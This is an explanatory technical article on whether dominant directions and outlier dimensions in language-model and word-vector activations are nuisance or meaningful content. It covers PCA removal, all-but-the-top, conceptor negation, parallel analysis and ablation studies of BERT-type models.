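# Dominant directions in neural network activations: nuisance or meaningful content

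## What a dominant direction is, and how it is estimated and removed

A neural network computes its output in layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, made up of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Image models compute similar vectors for the square patches of a picture. Much of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, consists of collecting these vectors, looking for structure in them and trying to connect that structure to what the network does.

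A direction is dominant if the activations have a large average component along it, or if it holds a disproportionate share of their variance. That share is often very large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Researchers often treat dominant directions as a nuisance, meaning variation irrelevant to the question at hand, and remove them before analysis. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes the direction is content, meaning that it represents something about the input and the model can use it. The size of a direction is not enough to determine whether it is nuisance or content.

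### Activations as sums of directions

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

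Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between tokens, and MLP_k is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. An activation from the middle of the model is therefore a sum of contributions that the researcher has to separate.

The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations. If so, the dot product of φ with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the strong version, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including concepts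 spread over several interacting subspaces. The hypothesis matters for removal because deleting a direction can remove unwanted content without also removing wanted content only if the two lie along different directions.

Part of a model's activations hardly depends on the input. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, over a set of fantasy stories, then did the same for science fiction and sports. Each average should represent its genre, but when ojorgensen looked up the eight vocabulary tokens that each one pointed to most strongly, seven were the same for all three genres, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the mean of activations in general, the fantasy vector gave "Elven" and "enchantment", and the science fiction vector gave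 "interstellar" and "asteroids". The post fairly calls this evidence anecdotal, but the shared mean had clearly hidden the differences between genres.

### The procedure

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to estimate the directions that remain dominant once the mean is gone. It runs as follows.

1. Collect n activations from one layer, each a vector x of d numbers.
2. Compute their mean μ and subtract it from every x.
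3. Compute the covariance matrix C, the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. It is a d-by-d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions u that C stretches without turning, so that Cu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along u. Sort them from largest to smallest and call them PC1, PC2 and so on. The variance share of a component is its λ divided by the sum of all of them.
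5. Choose a number k, and make the first k eigenvectors, each of length 1, the columns of a matrix U.
6. Replace each activation by x′ = (I − UUᵀ)(x − μ), where I is the identity matrix.

The last step is called projecting out. Uᵀ(x − μ) gives how far the activation extends along each of the k directions, multiplying by U turns those k numbers back into a vector, and the subtraction removes that vector. The result has no component along the chosen directions and is unchanged along all the others. Delisle and Tan did this with k = 1, using a mean over five million activations and a covariance matrix from 50,000 of them.

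PC1's share of the variance can depend heavily on which tokens are sampled and which layer is measured. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, PC1's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. A claim about a model's top component is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the selection of tokens.

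PCA also has built-in biases. Barez and colleagues point out that it ranks directions by variance across the whole dataset, while much of the interesting information depends on context. They add that it makes its directions orthogonal, although real concepts correlate and overlap. A principal component can easily blend several concepts.

### A two-number example

Suppose a network's activations have only two coordinates, (10a, b), where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean is zero. The variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the first principal component (PC1) is the first axis and accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%.

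Yet a and b each carry one bit of information about the input, because the factor of ten only makes a's values larger.

The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) agree on a and disagree on b. Their cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is 99/101, or 0.98. Projecting out PC1 turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. A researcher studying b would therefore call the two inputs near-duplicates before the removal and opposites after it, while one studying a would lose all the relevant information.

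The concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and projecting out PC1 leaves (0, 0.8), which removes 36% of its squared length. Whether this harms or improves v depends on what v was meant to track. Before the removal, its dot product with an activation is 6a + 0.8b, which always has the same sign as a, so v tracks b badly. After the removal, the dot product is 0.8b, which always has the same sign as b.

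A direction's share of the variance does not determine whether the model uses it. If the next layer puts zero weight on a and reads only b, it does not use PC1, even though PC1 accounts for 99% of the variance, whereas a layer that reads only a uses nothing else. But real transformers rescale activations to a standard size before most modules read them. Removing PC1 from (10, 1) leaves (0, 1), which raises b from about a tenth of the vector's length to all of it. After rescaling, b is therefore much larger than it would have been with PC1 present, so removing PC1 can change the output of a layer that gives it no weight.

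### Choosing how many components to remove

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed number of top directions, k. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, removed the mean and "a few" top directions from word vectors, and *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applied the same method to transformer activations, leaving k for the user to tune. A fixed k assumes either that the nuisance always occupies the same number of top directions or that there is a task score to tune against. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, name the choice of k as the method's main weakness, since a wrong value either destroys information or leaves noise behind. They review alternatives that shrink the leading components to a common level instead of deleting them. They also report evidence that in fine-tuned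 models the top directions hold the most essential information, in which case removing them does harm.

Another rule is to remove enough top components to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as half the variance of some neutral text. This adapts to the data, but it assumes that the directions with the most variance are the nuisance. A 50% rule also removes only one direction in a model where PC1 holds 97% of the variance, but may remove dozens in a model where the variance is spread out. In the older scree test, researchers plot the eigenvalues and cut at a visible gap, which assumes that a gap exists and that different people would see the same one.

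Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the guess with a comparison to shuffled data. The method shuffles each column separately, so that every coordinate keeps its values but loses its relation to the others. It then computes the components of the shuffled data, repeats both steps several times, and accepts a real component only if it is larger than its shuffled counterparts. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a version that uses 19 shuffles by default and requires the real component to be larger than all 19 counterparts.

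Shuffling destroys the correlations between coordinates but preserves each coordinate's variance, so this method only finds components that several coordinates share. On the (10a, b) data, it would nearly always return k = 0, treating the direction with 99% of the variance as noise, because the coordinates are already independent and shuffling changes nothing important. If the same points are rotated by 45 degrees, the method keeps that direction. Each coordinate then has variance 50.5, and the shuffled components have variances close to 50.5 as well. PC1 exceeds that level with a variance of 100, while the direction of b, with a variance of 1, falls far below it.

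Dobriban and Owen call this failure shadowing, where a giant factor raises the threshold for smaller ones. Their remedy, deflation, is to subtract the giant factor and test again on what remains. In the rotated example, the threshold then drops to 0.5 and b passes. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of existing versions of parallel analysis.

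Random-matrix theory gives a threshold without shuffling. If d coordinates were independent noise with variance 1, the eigenvalues estimated from n samples would spread around 1, with an upper edge at about (1 + √(d/n))². For 768 coordinates, the width of GPT-2's activations, and 50,000 samples, the edge is 1.26. Dobriban and Owen compute the corresponding edge for coordinates with unequal variances and accept any eigenvalue above it. The calculation assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a text are correlated.

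Statisticians built these tests to decide which components to keep. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) explains that keeping too few loses potentially crucial information for later steps, while keeping too many lets noise through. A researcher who deletes the top k components is instead deciding which to discard. A component that clears the threshold reflects real structure in the data, which is if anything a reason to hesitate before calling it noise. None of the rules for choosing k checks whether that structure is irrelevant.

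### Removing a direction from what?

"We projected out the top component" can describe three quite different acts.

A researcher can remove the direction from the activations while the model is running, so that later layers receive the altered vector. The model's output may then change or degrade severely.

The researcher can also remove the dominant direction only from the data used in an analysis. The model runs as normal, and the researcher projects the direction out of a copy of its activations before clustering them, comparing them or training another tool on them. Delisle and Tan's bypass is a version of this method, but they add PC1 back after the analysis so that the model still receives it.

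The last option is to remove the direction from a concept vector that has already been computed, replacing v with v′ = (I − UUᵀ)v, which leaves the model and the data unchanged. ojorgensen used a simple related method for genre vectors, subtracting a mean instead of projecting, and the resulting concept depended on which mean was subtracted. Subtracting the general mean from the sports vector still gave odd tokens such as "swirling" and "clenched", while subtracting the average over stories of several genres gave "spectators" and "scoreboard".

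Removing PC1 from a concept vector v and removing it from the data are easy to confuse because they sometimes give identical numbers. The dot product of the cleaned vector v′ with an activation x equals the dot product of v with the projected x. But a classifier retrained on the projected data may learn a new direction, whereas v′ is fixed. Even if a concept detector improves when PC1 is removed from its vector, neither operation shows what the model needs, because both leave the model's own activations unchanged.

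### Information, use and distortion

For any dominant direction, we can ask what information it carries about the input, whether the model uses it, and whether it distorts the researcher's measurements. In the two-number example, with a model that reads only b, PC1 carries one bit of information about the input, the model doesn't use it, and it badly distorts the cosine similarities. If the model reads only a instead, it does use PC1, but the other two answers don't change.

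A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as its sentiment, from activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to claim causal relevance from probing. They also recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control, to identify probes that would score well whatever labels they were given.

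Ablation addresses use. The researcher removes or replaces part of an activation inside the running model and measures how the output changes. For a single direction u of length 1, the common variants differ only in what goes into the gap:

- zero ablation: x − uuᵀx
- mean ablation: x − uuᵀ(x − μ)
- resampled ablation: x − uuᵀ(x − x̃), where x̃ is the activation from some other input

If we shift the example to (50 + 10a, b), the first coordinate is always 40 or 60. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which never occurs in the data. Mean ablation sets it to 50, which also never occurs but is closer to the real values, and resampling sets it to 40 or 60. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, not a neutral one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zero ablation can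 push later components outside their normal range, and found that a stripped-down model had to retain more components to perform well under it. Some of the damage in an ablation experiment may therefore come from the unusual replacement value rather than the missing information, an effect that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls spoofing. Ablation can also understate the importance of the removed information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere that keeps the output unchanged.

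Steering tests whether a model uses a direction by adding a multiple of a vector v to the activations, x + αv, and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. The vector is often a difference of means, the average activation over one class of texts minus the average over another. If the behaviour does change as expected, the direction has causal influence at that strength. Barez and colleagues caution that adding the vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

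A natural check for distortion is to compare the same measurement with and without the direction. Researchers often apply this check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large learned dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry, or latent, has a direction and an activation value for each token, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation, with a penalty or a hard limit that keeps most latents at zero. A dominant direction can account for most of that squared error, so an SAE can score well by rebuilding little else. In the two-number example, an autoencoder that returned (10a, 0) for every input would explain 99% of the variance but lose b completely.

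## Word vectors: removing the mean and the top components

Researchers removed dominant directions from word vectors before they did the same to transformer activations. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word and stays the same in every context. In the mid-2010s the best-known vectors came from Google's word2vec, which trains a small network to predict which words occur near each other, and Stanford's GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together. Both methods give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, so the cosine similarity of two vectors estimates how close the words are in meaning.

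Researchers were suspicious of the largest directions before either method existed. Earlier researchers built a large table of how strongly each word is associated with each context, factored it into singular vectors (close relatives of principal components), and used a word's position along the leading ones as its vector. In 2001 Caron proposed raising the singular values, which set the scale of each direction, to a power p. Liu, Ungar and Sedoc list 0, 0.25 and 0.5 as the values researchers later recommended, in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018). All three shrink the leading directions relative to the rest, whereas p = 1 changes nothing. Bullinaria and Levy argued in 2012 that the first singular vectors are the most contaminated by things other than word meaning.

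### All-but-the-top

Mu and Viswanath found that word2vec and GloVe vectors share a large common mean, with a length up to half the average length of the word vectors. After the mean is subtracted, much of what remains lies in roughly eight of 300 directions. Their algorithm, all-but-the-top, subtracts the vocabulary's mean and projects out the top D principal components. As a rule of thumb, they set D to about d/100, where d is the number of dimensions, so 300-dimensional vectors lose three components. In their main experiments, they removed three from word2vec and two from GloVe. They called the procedure counterintuitive because denoising normally discards the weakest directions and keeps the strongest.

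They tested all-but-the-top on lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the human ratings and the cosine similarities of the word vectors. Across seven lists and two sets of vectors, word2vec and GloVe, all-but-the-top raised 13 of 14 scores. The exception was GloVe on RG65, a list of only 65 pairs, where the score fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The average gain was about one point for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe.

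GloVe improved much more on sentence similarity. Each sentence's vector is the unweighted average of its word vectors, and the benchmark compares the cosine between two sentence vectors with human ratings of the pair. All ten scores rose, by an average of half a point for word2vec and 6.7 points for GloVe. On the 2015 edition of the main benchmark, GloVe rose from 47.2 to 57.3.

Mu and Viswanath found only small improvements on analogy questions ("man is to king as woman is to what?"), where there was less to gain. The usual method computes king − man + woman and looks for the nearest word. Subtracting "man" from "king" already cancels the common mean, along with anything else the two vectors share.

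### Word frequency

Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the leading components correlates with how common the word is. Liu and colleagues explain how this would distort similarity scores. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their coordinates along each principal component. A component that correlates with frequency therefore adds to the similarity of any two equally common words, whatever they mean.

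Suppose word vectors have length 1, and one coordinate encodes frequency, with a value of +0.6 for common words and −0.6 for rare ones. The rest of each vector then has length 0.8. If a common word and its rare synonym have a cosine of 0.9 between their remaining parts, their full cosine is 0.64 × 0.9 − 0.36, or about 0.22. If two unrelated common words have a cosine of 0.1 between their remaining parts, their full cosine is 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36, or about 0.42, so they appear more similar than the synonyms. Removing the frequency component changes the cosines to 0.9 for the synonyms and 0.1 for the unrelated words.

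The evidence that the method removes frequency information specifically is decent but indirect. Components that correlate with frequency may also carry other information, and removing anything irrelevant to similarity would improve the similarity score. Liu and colleagues add a hint from fastText, a later method that builds word vectors partly from vectors for word fragments. Neither all-but-the-top nor their own alternative visibly improved fastText vectors. They guess that the fragments had already suppressed the frequency information, but they did not test this.

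Frequency is a nuisance for judging meaning, but it is content for predicting the next word. A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its current activation h with that word's output vector. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Suppose the output vectors have a component along some direction u equal to ln p(w), the logarithm of word w's share of all text. If h equals u, and nothing else contributes, the probability of w is

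exp(ln p(w)) / Σ exp(ln p(w′)) = p(w), summed over all words w′.

When the context gives no clue, a model's best guess is to predict each word in proportion to its frequency. A model that represents frequency along one direction would need that direction to make this guess, and deleting it while the model runs would make every word equally likely. Mu and Viswanath deleted directions only from finished word vectors, so their benchmark gains don't show whether a model uses those directions.

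### Removing the first component from sentence vectors

Arora, Liang and Ma (2017) used a closely related step in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, where they build a sentence vector in two stages.

1. Average the sentence's word vectors, giving each word the weight a/(a + p(w)), where p(w) is its frequency and a is a small constant. With a = 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a very rare word gets a weight near 1.
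2. Collect the vectors of all sentences in the dataset, find their first component u, and project it out of each one.

All-but-the-top estimates its directions once from the vocabulary, but this method estimates u from the sentences in each dataset, so the same sentence can get a different vector in a different dataset. The method also doesn't subtract the mean. If the sentence vectors have a large common mean, u will point largely along it, and projecting out u will remove most of the mean.

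Arora and colleagues reported gains of 10% to 30% on sentence-similarity tasks and credited the weighting. *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (2019) objects that they compared their full method, weighting plus removal, with a plain average that had no component removed. With the component removed from both, the advantage of the weighting shrank but remained statistically significant for both sets of word vectors tested. So part of the reported gain came from the removal. The smaller advantage would make sense if both steps mostly correct for frequent words, the weighting by counting them less and the removal by subtracting what they add to nearly every sentence.

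### Shrinking components instead of deleting them

All-but-the-top either removes a component entirely or leaves it unchanged. Khodak and colleagues objected in 2018 that this risks removing too little or too much. To address this, Liu and colleagues proposed conceptor negation, which shrinks every component by an amount that depends on its variance.

A conceptor is a matrix C that reproduces a set of vectors as well as it can while staying small. It minimises the average of ‖v − Cv‖² plus a penalty of α⁻² times the sum of C's squared entries. The solution is

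C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where R is the average of vvᵀ over the word vectors. Because C reproduces the strongest directions best, I − C suppresses them most, and the method replaces each v with (I − C)v. If the vectors have mean zero, this multiplies a component with variance σ by

α⁻² / (σ + α⁻²).

Setting α = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and larger values shrink them more. Liu and colleagues used α = 2, so α⁻² is 0.25. A component with variance 0.01 then keeps 96% of its size, one with variance 0.25 keeps half, and one with variance 2.25 keeps a tenth.

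In the earlier two-number example, where the activations are (10a, b), the formula gives approximately (0.025a, 0.2b). The first coordinate, which had 99% of the variance, is now an eighth of the size of the second. A fixed measure such as cosine similarity now depends almost entirely on b, much as it would if the first coordinate had been deleted. But a classifier trained on the new vectors could still recover a by giving it a large weight. No multiplier is ever exactly zero, so in principle conceptor negation destroys no information.

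The table gives the averages of the published scores.

| Benchmarks | Vectors | Untreated | All-but-the-top | Conceptor negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (7 lists) | word2vec | 60.7 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (7 lists) | GloVe | 59.4 | 61.9 | 65.1 |
| Sentence similarity (5 sets) | word2vec | 62.0 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Sentence similarity (5 sets) | GloVe | 51.3 | 58.0 | 60.5 |

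Conceptor negation scored higher than all-but-the-top in 12 of the 14 word comparisons and 8 of the 10 sentence comparisons. Its worst result was on the 2012 sentence benchmark with word2vec, where it scored 54.3, below both all-but-the-top (57.7) and the untreated vectors (57.2). Most of that drop came from a subset of European Parliament sentences, where the score fell from 53.2 to 35.1.

These results do not settle whether gradual shrinkage caused the improvement, because conceptor negation also acts on many more directions than the two or three that all-but-the-top deletes. The comparison kept D fixed at those values, and a larger D might have narrowed the gap.

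The two methods performed more similarly when the vectors were used as input to a trained network. Liu and colleagues found them equivalent on text classification, and suggest that a network with enough training data can adjust to small differences in its inputs. They saw gains over untreated vectors on a dialogue task with only 600 training dialogues, where a network had to track what a user wanted from a restaurant. With word2vec vectors, average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 85.1% with all-but-the-top and 85.6% with conceptor negation. Nearly all of the gain came from one category, the type of food, where accuracy with the untreated vectors was 48.6%. In the other two categories, price and area, all-but-the-top did slightly worse than no treatment.

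### Vectors from BERT-type models

BERT and its successors compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the sentence around it. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad and colleagues applied all-but-the-top to every layer of four such models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. All four have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so the d/100 rule gives seven or eight components to delete. For the word tasks, they processed each word's vectors from 50 to 200 Wikipedia sentences and then averaged them into one.

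The average score over eight word-similarity lists rose from 0.55 to 0.68 in the last layer of BERT and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the last layer of XLNet. The average over three analogy sets rose by only about 0.01 in each model, which fits the earlier finding that analogy scores improve little. On one analogy set, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.29 at XLNet's embedding layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context.

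The researchers also trained a classifier on the vectors for six sentence tasks. The table shows scores for four of these tasks at selected layers, before and after applying all-but-the-top. The similarity scores are correlations and the others are accuracies.

| Model, layer | Does the passage answer the question? | Does one sentence imply the other? | Sentence similarity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
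| BERT, 12 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.73 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.67 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| GPT-2, 7 | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.72 | 0.25 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.27 → 0.47 | 0.85 → 0.85 |

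Scores improved most on sentence similarity and hardly changed on sentiment. Sajjad and colleagues describe all-but-the-top as comparable to or better than the raw vectors. That is fair for the averages at most layers, but at XLNet's layer 11 scores fell on all six tasks, before improving on most of them at the next layer. On a textual entailment test, scores fell at nine of XLNet's 13 layers (counting the embedding layer), but the test has only 277 examples, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

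It is unclear what the deleted components encoded in these models. Sajjad and colleagues guess that in BERT's lower layers the components may encode a token's position in the sentence, which would be a different nuisance from word frequency.

Z-scoring is simpler than all-but-the-top and often did better. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives all 768 coordinates the same variance without removing any directions. It raised GPT-2's sentence-similarity score at layer 7 from 0.25 to 0.82, slightly more than all-but-the-top did, and all-but-the-top never scored higher on the average of the six sentence tasks. Much of the information was evidently already in the raw vectors, but the classifier could not use it well at that scale. A few coordinates with extreme values can cause this problem.

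Rescaling also changed which layers supplied the individual coordinates that a standard method identified as the best predictors of a word's part of speech. BERT's last layer contributed the fewest of any layer with raw activations, but was among the largest contributors after z-scoring. In XLNet, the embedding layer went from contributing none to contributing the most. Sajjad and colleagues recommend normalising before this kind of analysis, but they also warn that z-scoring removes differences in variance, which can themselves indicate a coordinate's importance.

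### What embedding practice does now

These results are about old models. Developers who need sentence vectors now usually take them from transformers trained for that purpose, often with contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts farther apart. Removing the top components is an optional correction rather than a routine step.

Systems that still use static word vectors for speed tend to use PCA to keep the top components rather than remove them. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes two such systems, WordLlama and Model2Vec, which extract a fixed vector for each word from a larger transformer. Both use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions by dropping the weak components. Model2Vec also reduces the weight of frequent words, as Arora and colleagues did, which shortens those words' vectors.

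Ren, Sun and Liang, in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that current sentence-embedding models still add a nearly identical vector μ to every output. They compared subtracting μ with projecting out its direction. If the estimate of μ is slightly too long or too short, subtraction leaves that error in the embeddings. Projection removes the error because it removes everything along that direction, including any real differences between sentences.

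Projection consistently improved classification across 38 models on a large multilingual benchmark. The gain was more than twice its standard error in 29 models, and none showed a loss. Models with a longer μ tended to benefit more.

In a closer test of five models, Ren and colleagues found that all-but-the-top with a single component scored within 0.18 percentage points of projecting out the mean, even though the top component and the mean pointed in rather different directions. All-but-the-top also subtracts the mean, which may explain the similar scores. Full whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance, made all five models worse.

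## Outlier dimensions in BERT and GPT-2

Z-scoring treats each coordinate separately, so its success on BERT-type models suggests that single coordinates cause much of the trouble. In 2021 several groups found that these models have a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger or more variable than those of the others. Each outlier dimension is a dominant direction that lies along one of the network's own axes, so removing it only requires setting one number to zero. The groups disagreed about whether the models need these coordinates.

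### How one coordinate takes over cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two activations u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖).

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine similarity over random pairs of tokens. These averages add up to the expected cosine of two random tokens, which is near 0 if the vectors spread out evenly and near 1 if they lie in a narrow cone. Dividing a coordinate's average by this total gives its share of the expected cosine.

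The sample contained 500,000 pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows the three largest shares in selected layers, with static word vectors for comparison.

| Model, layer | Expected cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
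| XLNet, 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were always 180, it would add 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and the other 767 would add about 460 in total. Any two tokens would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, regardless of their meaning. The actual average cosine similarity in that layer is 0.88, because the large coordinate varies.

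A large but constant coordinate would raise every cosine without changing which pairs look more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore recomputed the cosines without the top coordinate and measured r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain. It was 0.998 for word2vec, 0.028 in XLNet's final layer and 0.046 in BERT's layer 11, where one of the 768 coordinates therefore accounted for most of the variation in cosine. In GPT-2's final layer, r² was 0.82 after removing one coordinate and 0.23 after removing three. (The published figures for removing five are identical to those for three in every transformer layer, which suggests an error in the table.)

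The outlier coordinates often vary with punctuation or position. In all four transformers, they take unusual values at full stops, at the first token of the input, or at both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between the first tokens of different inputs is above 0.99. For tokens elsewhere, the average is 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

### Standardising the coordinates

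Standardising is another name for z-scoring, after which no coordinate can contribute more to the average squared length than any other.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardising activations brings cosines closer to human judgements. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with human similarity ratings. Standardising improved the correlation in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT, and it worked best of the four corrections they tried.

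All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, generally helped, but agreement with human judgements remained poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing one component worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's final layer, removing components did not help significantly, however many were removed. Subtracting only the mean failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary too much for this to correct them. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector improved every layer, though often by less than standardising did.

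Earlier researchers had found that agreement with human ratings collapses in the final layers, and inferred that these layers lose information about word meaning as they specialise in the training task. After standardising, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so they had retained that information.

### Influence on similarity and influence on predictions

If a coordinate accounts for nearly all of the cosine, we might expect it to account for much of the model's behaviour too. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in one layer at a time, for the last four layers. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the missing or next word moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence

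D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)), summed over all words w,

where P holds the original probabilities and Q the new ones. It is zero when the two are identical. They averaged it over 10,000 predictions, then rescaled the results so that the influence of all 768 coordinates added up to 1, like the cosine shares.

Coordinates' contributions to cosine similarity did not match their influence on the models' predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that outlier dimensions are not the main influence on the models' behaviour and seem to handle only a small part of it, such as punctuation and position.

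### Disabling outliers in every layer

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked for outliers in the model's parameters rather than its activations. Each layer of a BERT-type model ends with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β. The researchers selected coordinates where both γ and β were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, with looser thresholds for two of the models. In BERT-base, the standard 12-layer version, these were coordinates 308 and 381.

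They disabled a coordinate by setting its γ and β to zero in every layer. Disabling two coordinates in BERT-base this way changes 48 of about 110 million parameters. They then measured the model's loss when filling in hidden words (lower is better).

| Model | Outliers disabled | Loss, intact | Loss, random coordinates disabled | Loss, outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
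| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

A loss of 2.30 means the model gives the correct word a typical probability of about 10%, and a loss of 4.53 means about 1%. Disabling the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect.

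Disabling the outliers also hurt models that had already been fine-tuned, or trained further, on specific language tasks. With both disabled, BERT-base lost 27.9 points on judging whether one sentence implies another, 20.8 on sentiment and 44.1 on sentence similarity. The two coordinates affected tasks differently. Disabling 308 alone lowered the sentence similarity score by 23.4 points but the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical by only about 2, while disabling 381 lowered sentence similarity by 4.4 and grammaticality by 22.2.

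When Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled both outliers before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the model could learn the tasks without them. The damage from disabling them after fine-tuning therefore shows that the model had come to depend on them, but not that they held information it couldn't get elsewhere.

Some of the damage may also come from rescaling. In BERT's layer 11, the expected cosine is 0.51, and the largest coordinate contributes 88.4% of it, or 0.45. A coordinate's contribution cannot exceed its average share of the squared length, so this coordinate holds at least 45% of the squared length on average. Without it, the next normalisation would enlarge everything else by roughly a third. Disabling ordinary coordinates does not cause this enlargement, so the random controls do not rule out rescaling as a cause.

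### The link to token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test on BERT-base over five fine-tuning runs. Removing the outliers lowered accuracy on the implication task from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates did not change it. They count a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it does unusual damage, because removing some coordinates with equally extreme parameters does little harm. Their finding that outliers matter is therefore partly true by definition.

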